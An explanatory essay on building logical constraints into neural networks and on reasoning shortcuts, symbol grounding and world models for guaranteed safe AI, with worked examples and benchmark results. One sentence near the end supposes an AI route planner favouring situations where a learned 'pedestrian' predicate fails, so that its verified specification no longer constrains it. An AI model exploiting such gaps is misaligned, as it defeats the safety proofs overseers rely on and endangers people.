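An assignment x makes each output true or false. Its probability P(x) is the product of p for every output that is true in x and 1 − p for every output that is false, where p is the network's probability that the output is true. Adding up P(x) over all assignments that satisfy the constraint is called weighted model counting.

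Suppose a network labels photos of pets, and exactly one of the labels "cat", "dog" and "rabbit" must be true. For one photo it gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Labels that are true | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only cat | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 |
| Only dog | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054 |
| Only rabbit | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024 |
| None | 0.216 |
| Two or three | 0.202 |

The probabilities of the three assignments that satisfy the rule add up to 0.582, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.582, or about 0.54. If training raises the probability of "cat" to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.39. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so engineers add semantic loss to the ordinary loss rather than using it alone. They can also apply it to unlabelled photos.

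Xu and colleagues chose this formula because, apart from a constant factor, it is the only one that meets a few reasonable requirements and some more technical conditions. Making a rule stricter must never lower the loss. An output that certainly satisfies the rule must have zero loss. If the rule fixes a single label, the loss must match the ordinary loss for that label.

Two ways of writing the same rule therefore always give the same loss. Fuzzy logic lacks this property. When Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of the "exactly one" rule, one had the value 1 whatever the network's outputs were, so the network could learn nothing from it.

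Semantic loss worked well when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, it raised a simple network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. Xu and colleagues also tested two harder rules, one for finding the shortest path through a 4×4 grid with missing connections and one for predicting how a person would rank four kinds of sushi.

| Task | Valid answers, without → with semantic loss | Fully correct answers, without → with semantic loss |
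|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | 7.0% → 69.9% | 5.6% → 28.5% |
| Sushi rankings | 2.7% → 55.3% | 1.0% → 13.6% |

These are large improvements, but three in ten of the predicted paths still weren't valid. One reason is that the loss reaches zero only when the network is certain to satisfy the rule, and the usual output functions approach certainty without reaching it. A more important reason is that semantic loss affects only training. For a new photo, the trained network might give 0.6 to "cat", 0.6 to "dog" and 0.1 to "rabbit". If the program counts every value above 0.5 as true, it labels the animal as both a cat and a dog. The semantic loss of that answer is about 0.8, but the finished system doesn't use this number.

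### Excluding violations

To rule out invalid answers altogether, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replaced the network's last layer. Their layer calculates

P(y) = q(y) × c(y) / Z

Here q(y) is the probability the network gives a complete answer y, and c(y) is 1 if y satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the sum of q(y) × c(y) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

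In the pet example, the layer gives zero probability to "none" and to "two or three", and divides the other probabilities by Z, which is 0.582. "Only cat" rises to 0.866, "only dog" to 0.093 and "only rabbit" to 0.041. No setting of the network's weights can make a forbidden answer possible, since any number multiplied by zero is zero. This proof covers every photo, including photos unlike anything in the training data.

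The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of Z. Both methods therefore have to calculate Z, but the layer repeats the calculation for every answer the finished system gives.

The layer can also represent dependencies between outputs. Suppose a path can go around either side of a lake, and the network gives each side a 50% chance. If the outputs are independent, a path that combines half of the left route with half of the right is as probable as either complete route. Ahmed and colleagues let the network combine several sets of probabilities, so that one set can describe the left route and another the right.

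When they repeated the grid and sushi tests, every answer was valid, and 37.6% of paths and 20.8% of rankings were fully correct, compared with 28.5% and 15.0% for semantic loss. They then used maps from the video game Warcraft II, on which the network had to find the path with the lowest total terrain weight across a 12×12 grid. With an ordinary last layer, 56.9% of its paths were valid and 55.0% matched the correct one exactly. With the new layer, all were valid and 78.2% matched. The rule made the network more accurate because it moved probability from impossible answers to possible ones.

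### Counting without listing every case

Three yes-or-no labels have only eight possible assignments, but a yes-or-no label for every tile of a 12×12 map gives about 2 × 10⁴³. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024) note in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* that weighted model counting is "#P-hard", meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method is fast for every formula.

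But many useful formulas have shortcuts. For the "exactly one" rule, a program can go through the labels in turn, tracking the probability that none so far is true and the probability that exactly one is.

| After | None so far | Exactly one so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (0.7) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Dog (0.2) | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 |
| Rabbit (0.1) | 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.216 | 0.62 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.582 |

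The result is the same 0.582. For 100 labels, this method needs a few hundred multiplications instead of a list of 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

Engineers can find such shortcuts automatically by compiling the formula. Software rewrites it as a circuit of ANDs and ORs, then replaces each AND with multiplication and each OR with addition. Without the rewriting, this arithmetic would usually give the wrong probability. For instance, suppose the labels are independent, with probability 0.7 for cat and 0.2 for dog. Adding these gives 0.9 for "cat or dog", which is too high because it counts the case with both animals twice. Rewriting the formula as "cat, or no cat and a dog" gives the correct probability, 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76.

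In a suitable circuit, the alternatives joined by an OR can never be true together, and the parts joined by an AND never share a variable. A computer can then compute the answer in one pass, in time proportional to the circuit's size. Engineers compile the formula once and reuse the circuit for every input.

The circuit may be too large, though, because in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Ahmed and colleagues say that real constraints usually contain enough repetition to keep it manageable, but it's hard to tell from a rule's wording whether this will be true. The circuit for "exactly one of these labels is true" stays manageable with thousands of labels, while the circuit for "these tiles form a path" quickly becomes difficult to handle as the map grows.

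### Other ways to build in a rule

DeepProbLog, the language from the digit-addition example, makes its answers consistent by calculating them from what the network recognises. It also compiles its rules into circuits, so it has the same difficulty with complicated rules.

CCN+ avoids the counting. As *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) explains, CCN+ puts the outputs in a fixed order and turns each constraint into if-then rules whose conditions come before their conclusion in that order. "Not a cat, or an animal" becomes "if cat, then animal". The layer then corrects the outputs one by one. If the network gives 0.8 to "cat" and 0.3 to "animal", the layer raises "animal" to 0.8. Any cut-off that classifies the photo as a cat will then also classify it as an animal.

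MultiplexNet takes a list of all the permitted alternatives and constructs its output to always fit one of them. This is practical for short lists, such as the three alternatives in the pet example, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that their path-finding tests would need a list with trillions of entries.

### Settling one variable at a time

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a more recent layer that can handle some much larger problems. It settles the variables in sequence instead of calculating the probability of every valid answer. Each variable can have many values, such as the nine possible digits for a Sudoku cell.

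If the most probable value of a variable is allowed, CASPER leaves the probabilities unchanged. Otherwise it projects them onto the allowed region, changing them only as much as needed to make an allowed value the most probable. It measures the change by the sum of the squared differences. Suppose the network gives 0.5 to red, 0.3 to yellow and 0.2 to blue, but the rules require yellow. If yellow's probability must exceed red's by a margin of 0.01, the new probabilities are 0.395 for red, 0.405 for yellow and 0.2 for blue.

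Konathala and colleagues prove that the most probable value after projection is always the allowed value with the highest original probability, so a program could pick it without the projection. The projection is useful because it changes the probabilities smoothly, which lets engineers train a network with the projection layer in place.

With several variables, an early choice can make a later one impossible. Suppose a network describes a shape by its colour, size and form, in that order, and two rules apply:

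- Big shapes are circles.
- Red shapes are triangles.

If the program first picks red and then big, no shape is left, because the object would have to be both a circle and a triangle. CASPER prevents this by compiling the rules before anyone uses the network. Software works backwards from the last variable and derives the missing rule, that an object can't be both big and red. Once the layer has picked red, it allows only small, which always leaves triangle as an option. Konathala and colleagues prove that the method never reaches a dead end as long as the original rules are consistent.

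Settling the variables in order saves a lot of time, but it can lead to a poor answer. Suppose the network gives 0.51 to red and 0.49 to blue, and 0.99 each to big and to circle. CASPER settles on red, and the rules then force it to output a small red triangle, to which the network gave an extremely low probability. A big blue circle also obeys the rules and has a probability of about 0.48. A semantic probabilistic layer that finds the most probable valid answer would choose it.

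### How CASPER performs

Konathala and colleagues compared CASPER with other methods on the Warcraft maps, this time with grids of up to 30×30. They stopped any method that took more than five seconds per training example. An optimal path is one with the lowest possible cost.

| Method | Valid, 12×12 | Optimal, 12×12 | Valid, 30×30 | Optimal, 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
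| DeepSoftLog (approximate) | 68.3% | 65.1% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| CTSketch (approximate) | 62.8% | 60.4% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | too slow | too slow |
| CASPER | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

The approximate methods simplify the logic to save time, and they don't guarantee that every output obeys the constraint. On the large maps, they did no better than the network alone. DeepProbLog and the semantic probabilistic layer were too slow even for the small maps.

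The semantic probabilistic layer timed out in Konathala and colleagues' test, although Ahmed and colleagues had used it successfully on 12×12 maps in 2022. Konathala and colleagues described the path rule to it differently, so the failure applies to that description and time limit. CASPER has a clear advantage on the larger maps, but its 73.9% rate of exact matches with the correct path is lower than the layer's 78.2% in 2022, although the two tests may differ in other respects.

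Most of the benefit comes from enforcing the rule in the finished system. When the researchers attached CASPER to an already trained network, 78.3% of the paths on small maps were optimal, almost the same as with joint training. When they trained with CASPER and then removed it, the share fell to 57.8%, slightly below the share for a network that had never used it. Engineers can therefore add such a layer to an existing network without retraining it.

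On large maps, 88% of CASPER's paths were valid but not optimal, though about 40% were within 10% of optimal. The main cause seems to be that the network misses information in the map image, which a better search can't recover. In a related experiment, an exhaustive search over paths that move only right or down, using the network's probabilities, produced optimal paths just 6.3% of the time.

For real navigation, engineers would probably have the network estimate how hard each tile is to cross, then use an ordinary route-finding program to calculate the path. Konathala and colleagues call this a strong alternative but leave it out of the comparison because they wanted to test networks that predict the path directly.

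The Sudoku test used boards whose clues were handwritten digits. One network read the clues and another filled in the board. With CASPER, 66% of the boards were correct, compared with 25% for CTSketch, the best of the other methods. The researchers then added a network that erased doubtful cells and a conventional solver that refilled them. This raised the scores to 84.7% for CASPER and 81.0% for CTSketch, so the solver removed most of CASPER's advantage.

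The Sudoku guarantee also applies only to each row, column or box separately, not to the whole board. Compiling the rules for the whole board was infeasible, so the researchers applied CASPER to each of the 27 groups on its own. Every cell belongs to three groups, so changing a cell to repair its column can create a duplicate in its row.

In the third test, a network read up to 1,024 handwritten digits and predicted their total, which had to equal the sum of the digits it read. With 16 digits, the network alone produced a matching total only 4.3% of the time. With CASPER, the total always matched, and it was correct for about 85% of the examples. With 1,024 digits, the total still always matched but was correct only 2.4% of the time, because the network nearly always misread some digits. Ordinary code that adds up the digits would also guarantee a match. CTSketch calculates its totals this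 way and was correct 2.3% of the time.

### The cost of compiling

The time CASPER needs for compilation grows at most in proportion to

(r + n) × k^(w + 1)

where r is the number of rules, n is the number of variables and k is the largest number of values that a variable can have. The exponent contains w, the largest number of earlier variables to which any variable is tied, including ties that appear during compilation. Adding rules or variables costs little if they are only loosely connected. Each extra tie can multiply the cost by k.

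In a single Sudoku row, the last cell is tied to eight others, so k^(w + 1) is 9⁹, or about 390 million. On a whole board, every cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others. Whatever order the program uses, the last cell is tied to at least 20 earlier ones, so k^(w + 1) is at least 9²¹, or about 10²⁰.

The rule for paths has a similar problem, because w grows with the width of the map. Konathala and colleagues avoided this by describing the route as a sequence of positions. Each position then depends only on the one before, so w is 1 for a map of any size. This description also permits routes that cross themselves, so a simple program removes the loops afterwards.

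Even so, compiling the rule for a 30×30 map took 32 hours at first. The researchers then removed positions the route could never occupy at a given step, such as tiles too far from the start, which cut the time to 16 minutes. Limiting the route to 80 steps, the length of the longest best path in their data, reduced the time to nine seconds.

Konathala and colleagues describe CASPER as needing no problem-specific engineering beyond specifying the rules, but specifying them can be hard. In their own case, someone had to find a description that the software could compile, and many rules may not have one. A rule that ties every part of a power grid to every other part could be as hard to compile as a whole Sudoku board, even if it takes only a sentence to write down.

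### Rules about quantities

CASPER works only for variables with a finite list of values. Many safety rules concern continuous quantities, such as temperatures or doses, and often apply only in certain conditions, such as "if the room is above 30 degrees, run either the fan at 80% or more, or the chiller at 50% or more". The choice between fan and chiller creates two regions of permitted settings.

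*DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) presents a layer that moves the network's output to the nearest point that satisfies every rule that applies to the current input. In one of the paper's illustrations, the permitted values are 0 to 3 and 7 to 10. The network outputs 4.5, and the layer moves it to 3, the nearest permitted value.

A computer can solve this kind of problem quickly if the permitted region has no gaps. But filling the gap between 3 and 7 would make the network's output of 4.5 acceptable. Pal and Li avoid this by recording each permitted value's distance from the output before they fill the gap. The distance is 1.5 for 3 and 2.5 for 7. Points in the gap then get distances that rise in a straight line from 1.5 to 2.5, so the smallest distance is at 3, which is a permitted value.

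The guarantee depends on the kind of solver. If the network outputs 5, both 3 and 7 are at a distance of 2, and so is every point on the line between them. A solver that always returns a corner of the region will give 3 or 7, but another kind might give 5, which breaks the rule. Pal and Li prove that the rules hold exactly if the solver returns a corner, as the widely used simplex method does.

The layer also has to process every combination of alternatives. Seven rules with two alternatives each give 128 combinations, and each further rule doubles the number. In a simulated cooling system with up to seven rules at once, the layer took about 29 milliseconds per decision, compared with less than a thousandth of a millisecond for the network alone, but this is fast enough for a cooling system. A version that needs less computation treats each rule separately, but it loses the guarantee and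 broke some rules in the tests.

With the full version, every output in the cooling test satisfied the rules, even when the conditions changed. Its settings were also closer to the ideal ones than those of networks trained with penalties. Rules helped less in a second test, which involved identifying blood cell types from gene activity. The layer improved accuracy when training data were scarce, but the unconstrained network was more accurate with more data.

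The gene rules sometimes contradicted each other, so no answer could satisfy them all. The layer then passed on the network's answer unchanged, and Pal and Li excluded these cases when they measured how often the rules held. Passing on the answer unchanged is reasonable in a laboratory test but dangerous in a safety system, because a mistake that makes the rules contradict each other also removes the protection. A pump or a vehicle should switch to a cautious backup instead.

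### Constraining a language model

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. In grammar-constrained decoding, a separate program tracks which tokens could still lead to a text that fits a given grammar. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

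Such a grammar can restrict the content of an output as well as its format. For the insulin pump, it could permit only the commands "Deliver N units", with N from 0 to 10, and "Call a doctor". After "Deliver 1", the model could add a zero or go on to "units", but it couldn't write 12. The guarantee covers only finished texts, so a program still has to reject a command that is cut off.

Choosing token by token causes the same difficulty as CASPER's fixed order, and here it could harm the patient. Suppose the model begins with "Deliver" with probability 0.9 and "Call" with probability 0.1. After "Deliver", it gives 99% of the probability to doses above 10 units. The grammar permits "Deliver", so the program leaves its probability at 0.9. The program then removes all the large doses, leaving only small ones, so the pump delivers insulin 90% of the time.

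A semantic probabilistic layer would compare complete commands. The permitted doses have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and calling a doctor has 0.1. After renormalising, the model would call a doctor about 92% of the time. Both methods produce only commands that the grammar permits, but only the semantic probabilistic layer preserves the relative probabilities the model gave those commands.

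A language model's probabilities usually can't be renormalised exactly, because that would require adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of possible texts. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to account for the rest of the text without listing every continuation. Konathala and colleagues cite Ctrl-G, a 2024 system, as an example of building constraints into language generation.

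### Valid answers can still be wrong

Each of these guarantees means that the output satisfies a formula. The protection this gives depends on how many bad answers the formula excludes. A dose of 10 units satisfies the 10-unit limit but can be dangerous for a patient who needs none.

Ahmed and colleagues tested their layer on 12 classification tasks in which the categories form a hierarchy, so anything in a subcategory must also be in the category above it. The layer always respected the hierarchy, but in one task about gene functions it got the complete set of categories right only 3.8% of the time.

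Konathala and colleagues warn of two dangers in fields such as medicine. The layer will enforce a mistaken constraint as reliably as a correct one, and if every answer looks valid, people may overlook the wrong ones. For example, a system that recommends medicines might never combine two drugs known to interact badly, yet still recommend a compatible pair for the wrong disease.

Constraint layers can hide signs that a network is failing. On the 30×30 maps, 94% of the unconstrained network's paths were invalid, so anyone who looked at them could see the problem. After CASPER corrected them, they all looked like sensible routes. Engineers could preserve the warning by recording how much the layer changes each output and sending heavily corrected answers to a person or a backup system.

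A network can also satisfy a formula while its symbols stand for the wrong things, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) points out that several meanings of the symbols may satisfy all the constraints.

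## Do the symbols mean what the constraint assumes?

The rule "stop if there is a pedestrian" protects pedestrians only if the symbol `pedestrian` is true when one is there. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols come to stand for the right things. Mättas and colleagues distinguish it from a looser use of "grounding", which describes chatbots that look up documents or cite sources. Doing either doesn't by itself give a symbol its meaning.

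In an ordinary program, the programmer decides what each symbol means. In many neurosymbolic systems, a network supplies the symbols, and engineers train it only on the final answers because labelling every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of images is expensive. The network can then use the symbols in any way that produces the right answers.

### Two wrong readings, one right answer

Suppose a system is given two images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1, and has to answer whether the digits differ. A network reads each image separately, and a fixed rule compares the two readings. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, both readings are always wrong, but they still differ exactly when the digits differ. Every answer is right, so more training data of this kind won't correct the network. The mistake appears only when someone uses the network for another task, such as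 adding the digits, where the system will answer that two zeros make 2.

This reasoning shortcut is easy to repair, because anyone who checks a few digits will notice the swap and can switch the names back. But a network that processes both images together might learn to output "0, 0" for any two equal digits and "0, 1" for any two different ones. The answers would still be right, but the symbols would no longer record which digits were in the images, and renaming them couldn't recover that information.

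### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues gave the first in-depth analysis of the problem in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). They assume that each image has one true set of symbols, g, and that the rule derives one answer from it. A map α describes which symbols the network reports for each g. The number of shortcuts is then

(number of maps α with rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

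Two images have four true combinations. If the network processes both images together, it can report either of two combinations for each true one without changing the answer. That gives 2⁴ = 16 maps, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If it processes each image separately, only the correct map and the one that swaps the two symbols preserve the answer, so there is one shortcut.

The number of shortcuts grows quickly when a rule gives the same answer for many combinations of concepts. For example, the rule "stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light" gives "stop" for three combinations: a pedestrian only, a red light only, or both. A network can report any of the three for each combination and still output "stop", so there are 3³ = 27 possible maps. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. If the training labels also gave the reason for each stop, every combination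 would have its own label and there would be no shortcuts.

Gaps in the training data create more shortcuts. Suppose a system learns to add digits from just two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The first fixes the value of the 5, which then fixes the 4 and the 3, and the 3 fixes the 2. More examples can't remove the shortcuts when the task is to check whether two digits are equal, because a pair of zeros has the same label as a pair of ones.

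The network's design also affects whether it learns shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on all possible pairs of digits until they had 30 that predicted the sums almost perfectly. When the network processed both digits at once, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog systems and 82.9% of those trained with semantic loss learned a shortcut. None of the systems did when the network processed each digit separately.

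Reading the digits separately wasn't enough when the training data had gaps. In another experiment, the data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and never an even digit with an odd one. A network can then read 4 and 8 as 3 and 9, for instance, because both pairs add up to 12. The F1 score penalises both false detections and missed ones, and has a maximum of 100. The network trained with semantic loss had an F1 score of 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits.

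### Pedestrians and red lights

The same thing can happen in driving. Under the stopping rule, a car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops wherever it should. But if a passenger asks why it stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation will mention a red light that isn't there. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance and add a rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will follow its rules and drive at a pedestrian during an emergency.

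Marconato and colleagues tested for such errors on a dataset of real dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as "red light" and "road clear", and four possible actions. DeepProbLog, which guarantees that its actions are consistent with the concepts it reports, scored 71.4 on the actions but 39.4 on the concepts.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench to test what happens under new rules. rsbench is a collection of tasks known to have shortcuts. One task uses computer-generated traffic scenes and includes an ambulance version. A perfect F1 score is 1.

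| Model | Actions | Concepts | Actions under the ambulance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (fuzzy logic) | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck (some concept labels) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog's concepts were barely better than those the researchers extracted from an ordinary network, which has no named symbols. The extraction method adds noise, so the ordinary network's concepts may have been somewhat better than measured. Writing the rule in logic therefore did little to give the symbols their intended meaning.

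rsbench also includes a program that estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a model. For a task that asks whether an odd number of three bits are 1, it found 24 maps that fit when the data covered every case and 192 when there was only one example. A newer method, in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, checks whether the rules leave exactly one possible meaning. It isn't enough to check that no two symbols can trade places, because more complicated shortcuts may remain. The general problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly for every set of rules.

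### Are large pretrained models affected?

The pretrained model in the table is CLIP, a 2021 model trained on a huge number of captioned images. It did best on the ambulance rule but had the lowest concept score. In an rsbench task about patterns of coloured shapes, it scored 0.99 on the answers and 0.32 on the concepts.

Pretraining may help, because a model that matches millions of pictures with captions has to tell red from round, and captions work a little like concept labels. In their review *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025, revised August 2026), Marconato, Morettin and colleagues find this plausible but urge caution. They cite studies from 2025 in which models that handle both images and text failed to identify some basic visual concepts. They also cite a 2025 study by Stein and colleagues in which language models had to invent both the symbols and the program for a task.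 The models sometimes solved the task accurately with symbols whose names didn't match what they stood for.

The review leaves open whether large models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because the theory assumes a fixed rule that people supply. Today's models are much more capable than CLIP and probably recognise pedestrians far better. But after engineers train a model further on driving decisions alone, its symbol `pedestrian` may not stand for pedestrians, even if the model can recognise them.

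Systems that learn the rules as well as the symbols can go wrong in even more ways. A wrong rule can compensate for wrong symbols, and labelling the concepts doesn't always lead the system to the right rule.

### The dispute over independence

If a network can't determine which of two meanings is right, its output should at least reflect that uncertainty. Many neurosymbolic systems can't represent it properly because they treat the symbols as independent given the input and multiply their separate probabilities, as in the earlier pet example.

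van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, show the difficulty with one small constraint: a traffic light is never red and green at once. Suppose glare hides which of the two lamps is lit. The sensible answer is a 50% chance of red only and a 50% chance of green only. But if red and green each have a probability of 0.5 and are independent, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which violates the constraint.

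The product is zero only if one of the two probabilities is zero. Training that penalises violations therefore pushes the network to rule out one colour with certainty, although nothing in the image justifies that. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that to satisfy any constraint fully, an independent network must be certain about enough symbols to guarantee that the constraint holds whatever the values of the rest. They also prove that the best solutions are usually disconnected from each other, which makes training harder.

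Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that the bias comes from using only half of the loss function. They argue that semantic loss, in its original form, also trains the model on examples that violate the constraint. They represented each of the two lamps with an image of a 0 or a 1, and did not observe the bias when they trained DeepProbLog on 3,200 examples, including many labelled as violations because both lamps were on.

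The reply shows that independent networks can learn well from suitable data. However, real traffic lights almost never show red and green together, so engineers may have no violations to train on. The experiment also used images that made it clear which lamps were on. When an image is ambiguous, a pair of independent probabilities still can't express "one or the other, but not both".

Assuming independence can prevent a system from representing uncertainty about a shortcut. In the task of comparing two digits, a system that accounted for the possible swap would read an image of 1 and 0 as "1, 0" or "0, 1" with equal probability. Independent probabilities of 0.5 for each digit would also put a total probability of 0.5 on "0, 0" and "1, 1", which give the wrong answer. According to the review by Marconato and colleagues, van Krieken and co-workers proved in 2025 that independence prevents systems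 from representing this kind of uncertainty under most rules.

### Diffusion models as a response

Neurosymbolic diffusion models, which van Krieken and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoid the problem by assigning values to the symbols in several steps. All the symbols start out masked, meaning they have no value yet. At each step, the network uses the image and any values already chosen to fill in some of the remaining symbols.

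In the digit example, the model might first label the left image 0 or 1 with equal probability, then give the right image the other digit in the next step. The combinations "1, 0" and "0, 1" each get half of the probability, and the impossible ones get none. Within a single step the model still treats the symbols as independent, so engineers can reuse existing methods for calculating with rules.

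An older method, bears, trains several networks and rewards them for finding different shortcuts. One might read pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for both concepts but high confidence for "green light", on which they agree. Marconato and colleagues report that the diffusion model matches or beats bears at recognising concepts in unfamiliar conditions, and that its confidence reflects its accuracy at least as well.

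### What the remedies cost

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. In the dashcam experiment, it raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, while the action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Part of the remaining error came from poor labels for left turns. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations. A large pretrained model could supply labels with little human effort, but it would add its own mistakes.

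*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes having engineers label only a few typical examples of each concept. The network then classifies new images by their similarity to these examples. If each concept forms a clear cluster, this can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling. But a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van may not resemble any of the examples.

Training on several tasks at once can work very well. Marconato and colleagues had DeepProbLog learn sums and products from the same three kinds of digit pair. Its digit score was 0 with sums alone and 37.6 with products alone, but 99.8 with both. Engineers could train the driving network on ordinary cars and ambulances together, so that confusing pedestrians with red lights would cause wrong answers during training.

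The extra task needs its own labels, and not every task will work. In the earlier case of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, for example, a system that also learns to pick the larger digit can still read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 4 and the 2 as 1, and get both the sums and the comparisons right. Researchers don't yet have an efficient way to construct tasks that remove all the shortcuts.

Some remedies need no labels. Engineers can require the network to redraw the image from its symbols, which stops it from using one symbol for two different digits but not from swapping their symbols. They can also make it process each object separately, but in a street scene something first has to find the objects. In the experiment with even and odd digits, no single addition that the researchers tried brought DeepProbLog's digit score above 0.1. Combining redrawing, some concept labels and a term that encourages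 varied use of the symbols raised it to 96.2.

Models that output uncertainty estimates show where the shortcuts are, though they don't remove them. Engineers can then use fewer labels by labeling only the uncertain concepts. These methods need more computing, since bears uses 5 to 10 networks and a diffusion model takes several steps per answer. Someone also has to decide what the system does when its uncertainty is high. An ambulance that can't distinguish pedestrians from red lights could stop for both, which is safe for pedestrians but defeats the purpose of the emergency rule.

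### Proofs about learned symbols

Shortcuts don't matter for every use. A system with a shortcut can still give accurate answers that obey a rule when conditions match the training data, and some uses require only that. Shortcuts also don't affect the insulin pump's 10-unit limit, because it doesn't depend on a learned symbol.

Symbols can have the wrong meaning when a specification contains neural predicates. For example, a verifier might prove that a car stops whenever `pedestrian` is true, with a trained network defining `pedestrian`. Marconato and colleagues point out that if the network has learned the wrong concept, the proved property doesn't mean what its author intended. A proof checker would find no error. If the car's controller uses the same network and the network misses someone standing on the road, both the controller and the specification will treat the road as clear.

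The GS AI scale for specifications ranks formal definitions that people can inspect above learned judgements. A formula such as "always, if pedestrian then stop" is written as a formal definition, but people can inspect only its logical form, because the meaning of `pedestrian` is a learned judgement stored in the network's weights.

Engineers can measure how often the predicate is wrong and include that figure in the guarantee. If the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the proof doesn't cover those pedestrians. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a million would take about three million labelled pedestrians, by the same arithmetic as for testing a whole system. An AI that plans routes or manoeuvres could also push the real error rate above the measured one by favouring situations in which the predicate fails, because the specification doesn't block its plans there.

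## Can the world be modelled in programs people can check?

Even if the symbol `pedestrian` does stand for pedestrians, proving that a car will avoid them requires a description of how pedestrians, cars and roads can behave. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI want this description, called a world model, to be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything that does happen but may also include events that never do.

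If a specification says that a machine must stay below 60 degrees, Nora Ammann's model, which guarantees only that the temperature will stay below 50, is enough for a proof. If the limit is 45, the proof fails, even when the machine is at 31 degrees and in no danger. An over-approximation can cause false alarms like this one, but not false reassurance.

In their definition of GS AI, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and over-approximates those effects "if feasible". The qualification matters because nobody can tell that a model is sound just by reading it. Someone has to show from physics or measurements that, for example, the temperature can't reach 50.

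### Leaving human behaviour open

A model can represent ignorance through nondeterminism, which means listing what might happen without assigning probabilities. The verifier then has to prove that the specification holds for every possibility. The driving example treated the car in front this way, allowing its driver to brake at any rate up to a limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing the same for people in general. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

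Imprecise probability is less extreme, giving a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose the delivery robot from earlier has a plan that fails with probability 0.0001 on a dry floor and 0.02 on a wet one, and the floor is wet whenever a cleaner has just mopped it.

| Assumed chance of a wet floor | Failure probability the engineers can promise |
|---|---|
| Exactly 10% | 0.002 |
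| Between 5% and 30% | 0.006 |
| Unknown (nondeterminism) | 0.02 |

Looser assumptions are easier to defend, but they allow fewer useful actions. If the operators tolerate a failure probability of 0.005, the robot can make its delivery only under the first assumption. A model in which anything can happen is sound, but it would rule out every action that could matter. Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks it is absurd to claim that engineers can make over-approximations of the real world both sound and tight enough to be useful.

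Engineers also need a language for writing such models. Ammann wants the language ARIA is funding to handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can justifiably put a probability on.

### Models that AI writes as code

Engineers already write world models by hand for some aircraft and car controllers. For anything much more complicated, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write them as programs. They argue that a world model can be far simpler than the AI that acts in the world. The rules of chess, for instance, are much shorter than a program that plays chess well.

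Early experiments used simple games such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) had GPT-4 write a Python function that takes the positions of all the objects and a move, and returns the new positions. Software compared the function's predictions with every recorded move and sent any mistakes back to GPT-4 to correct.

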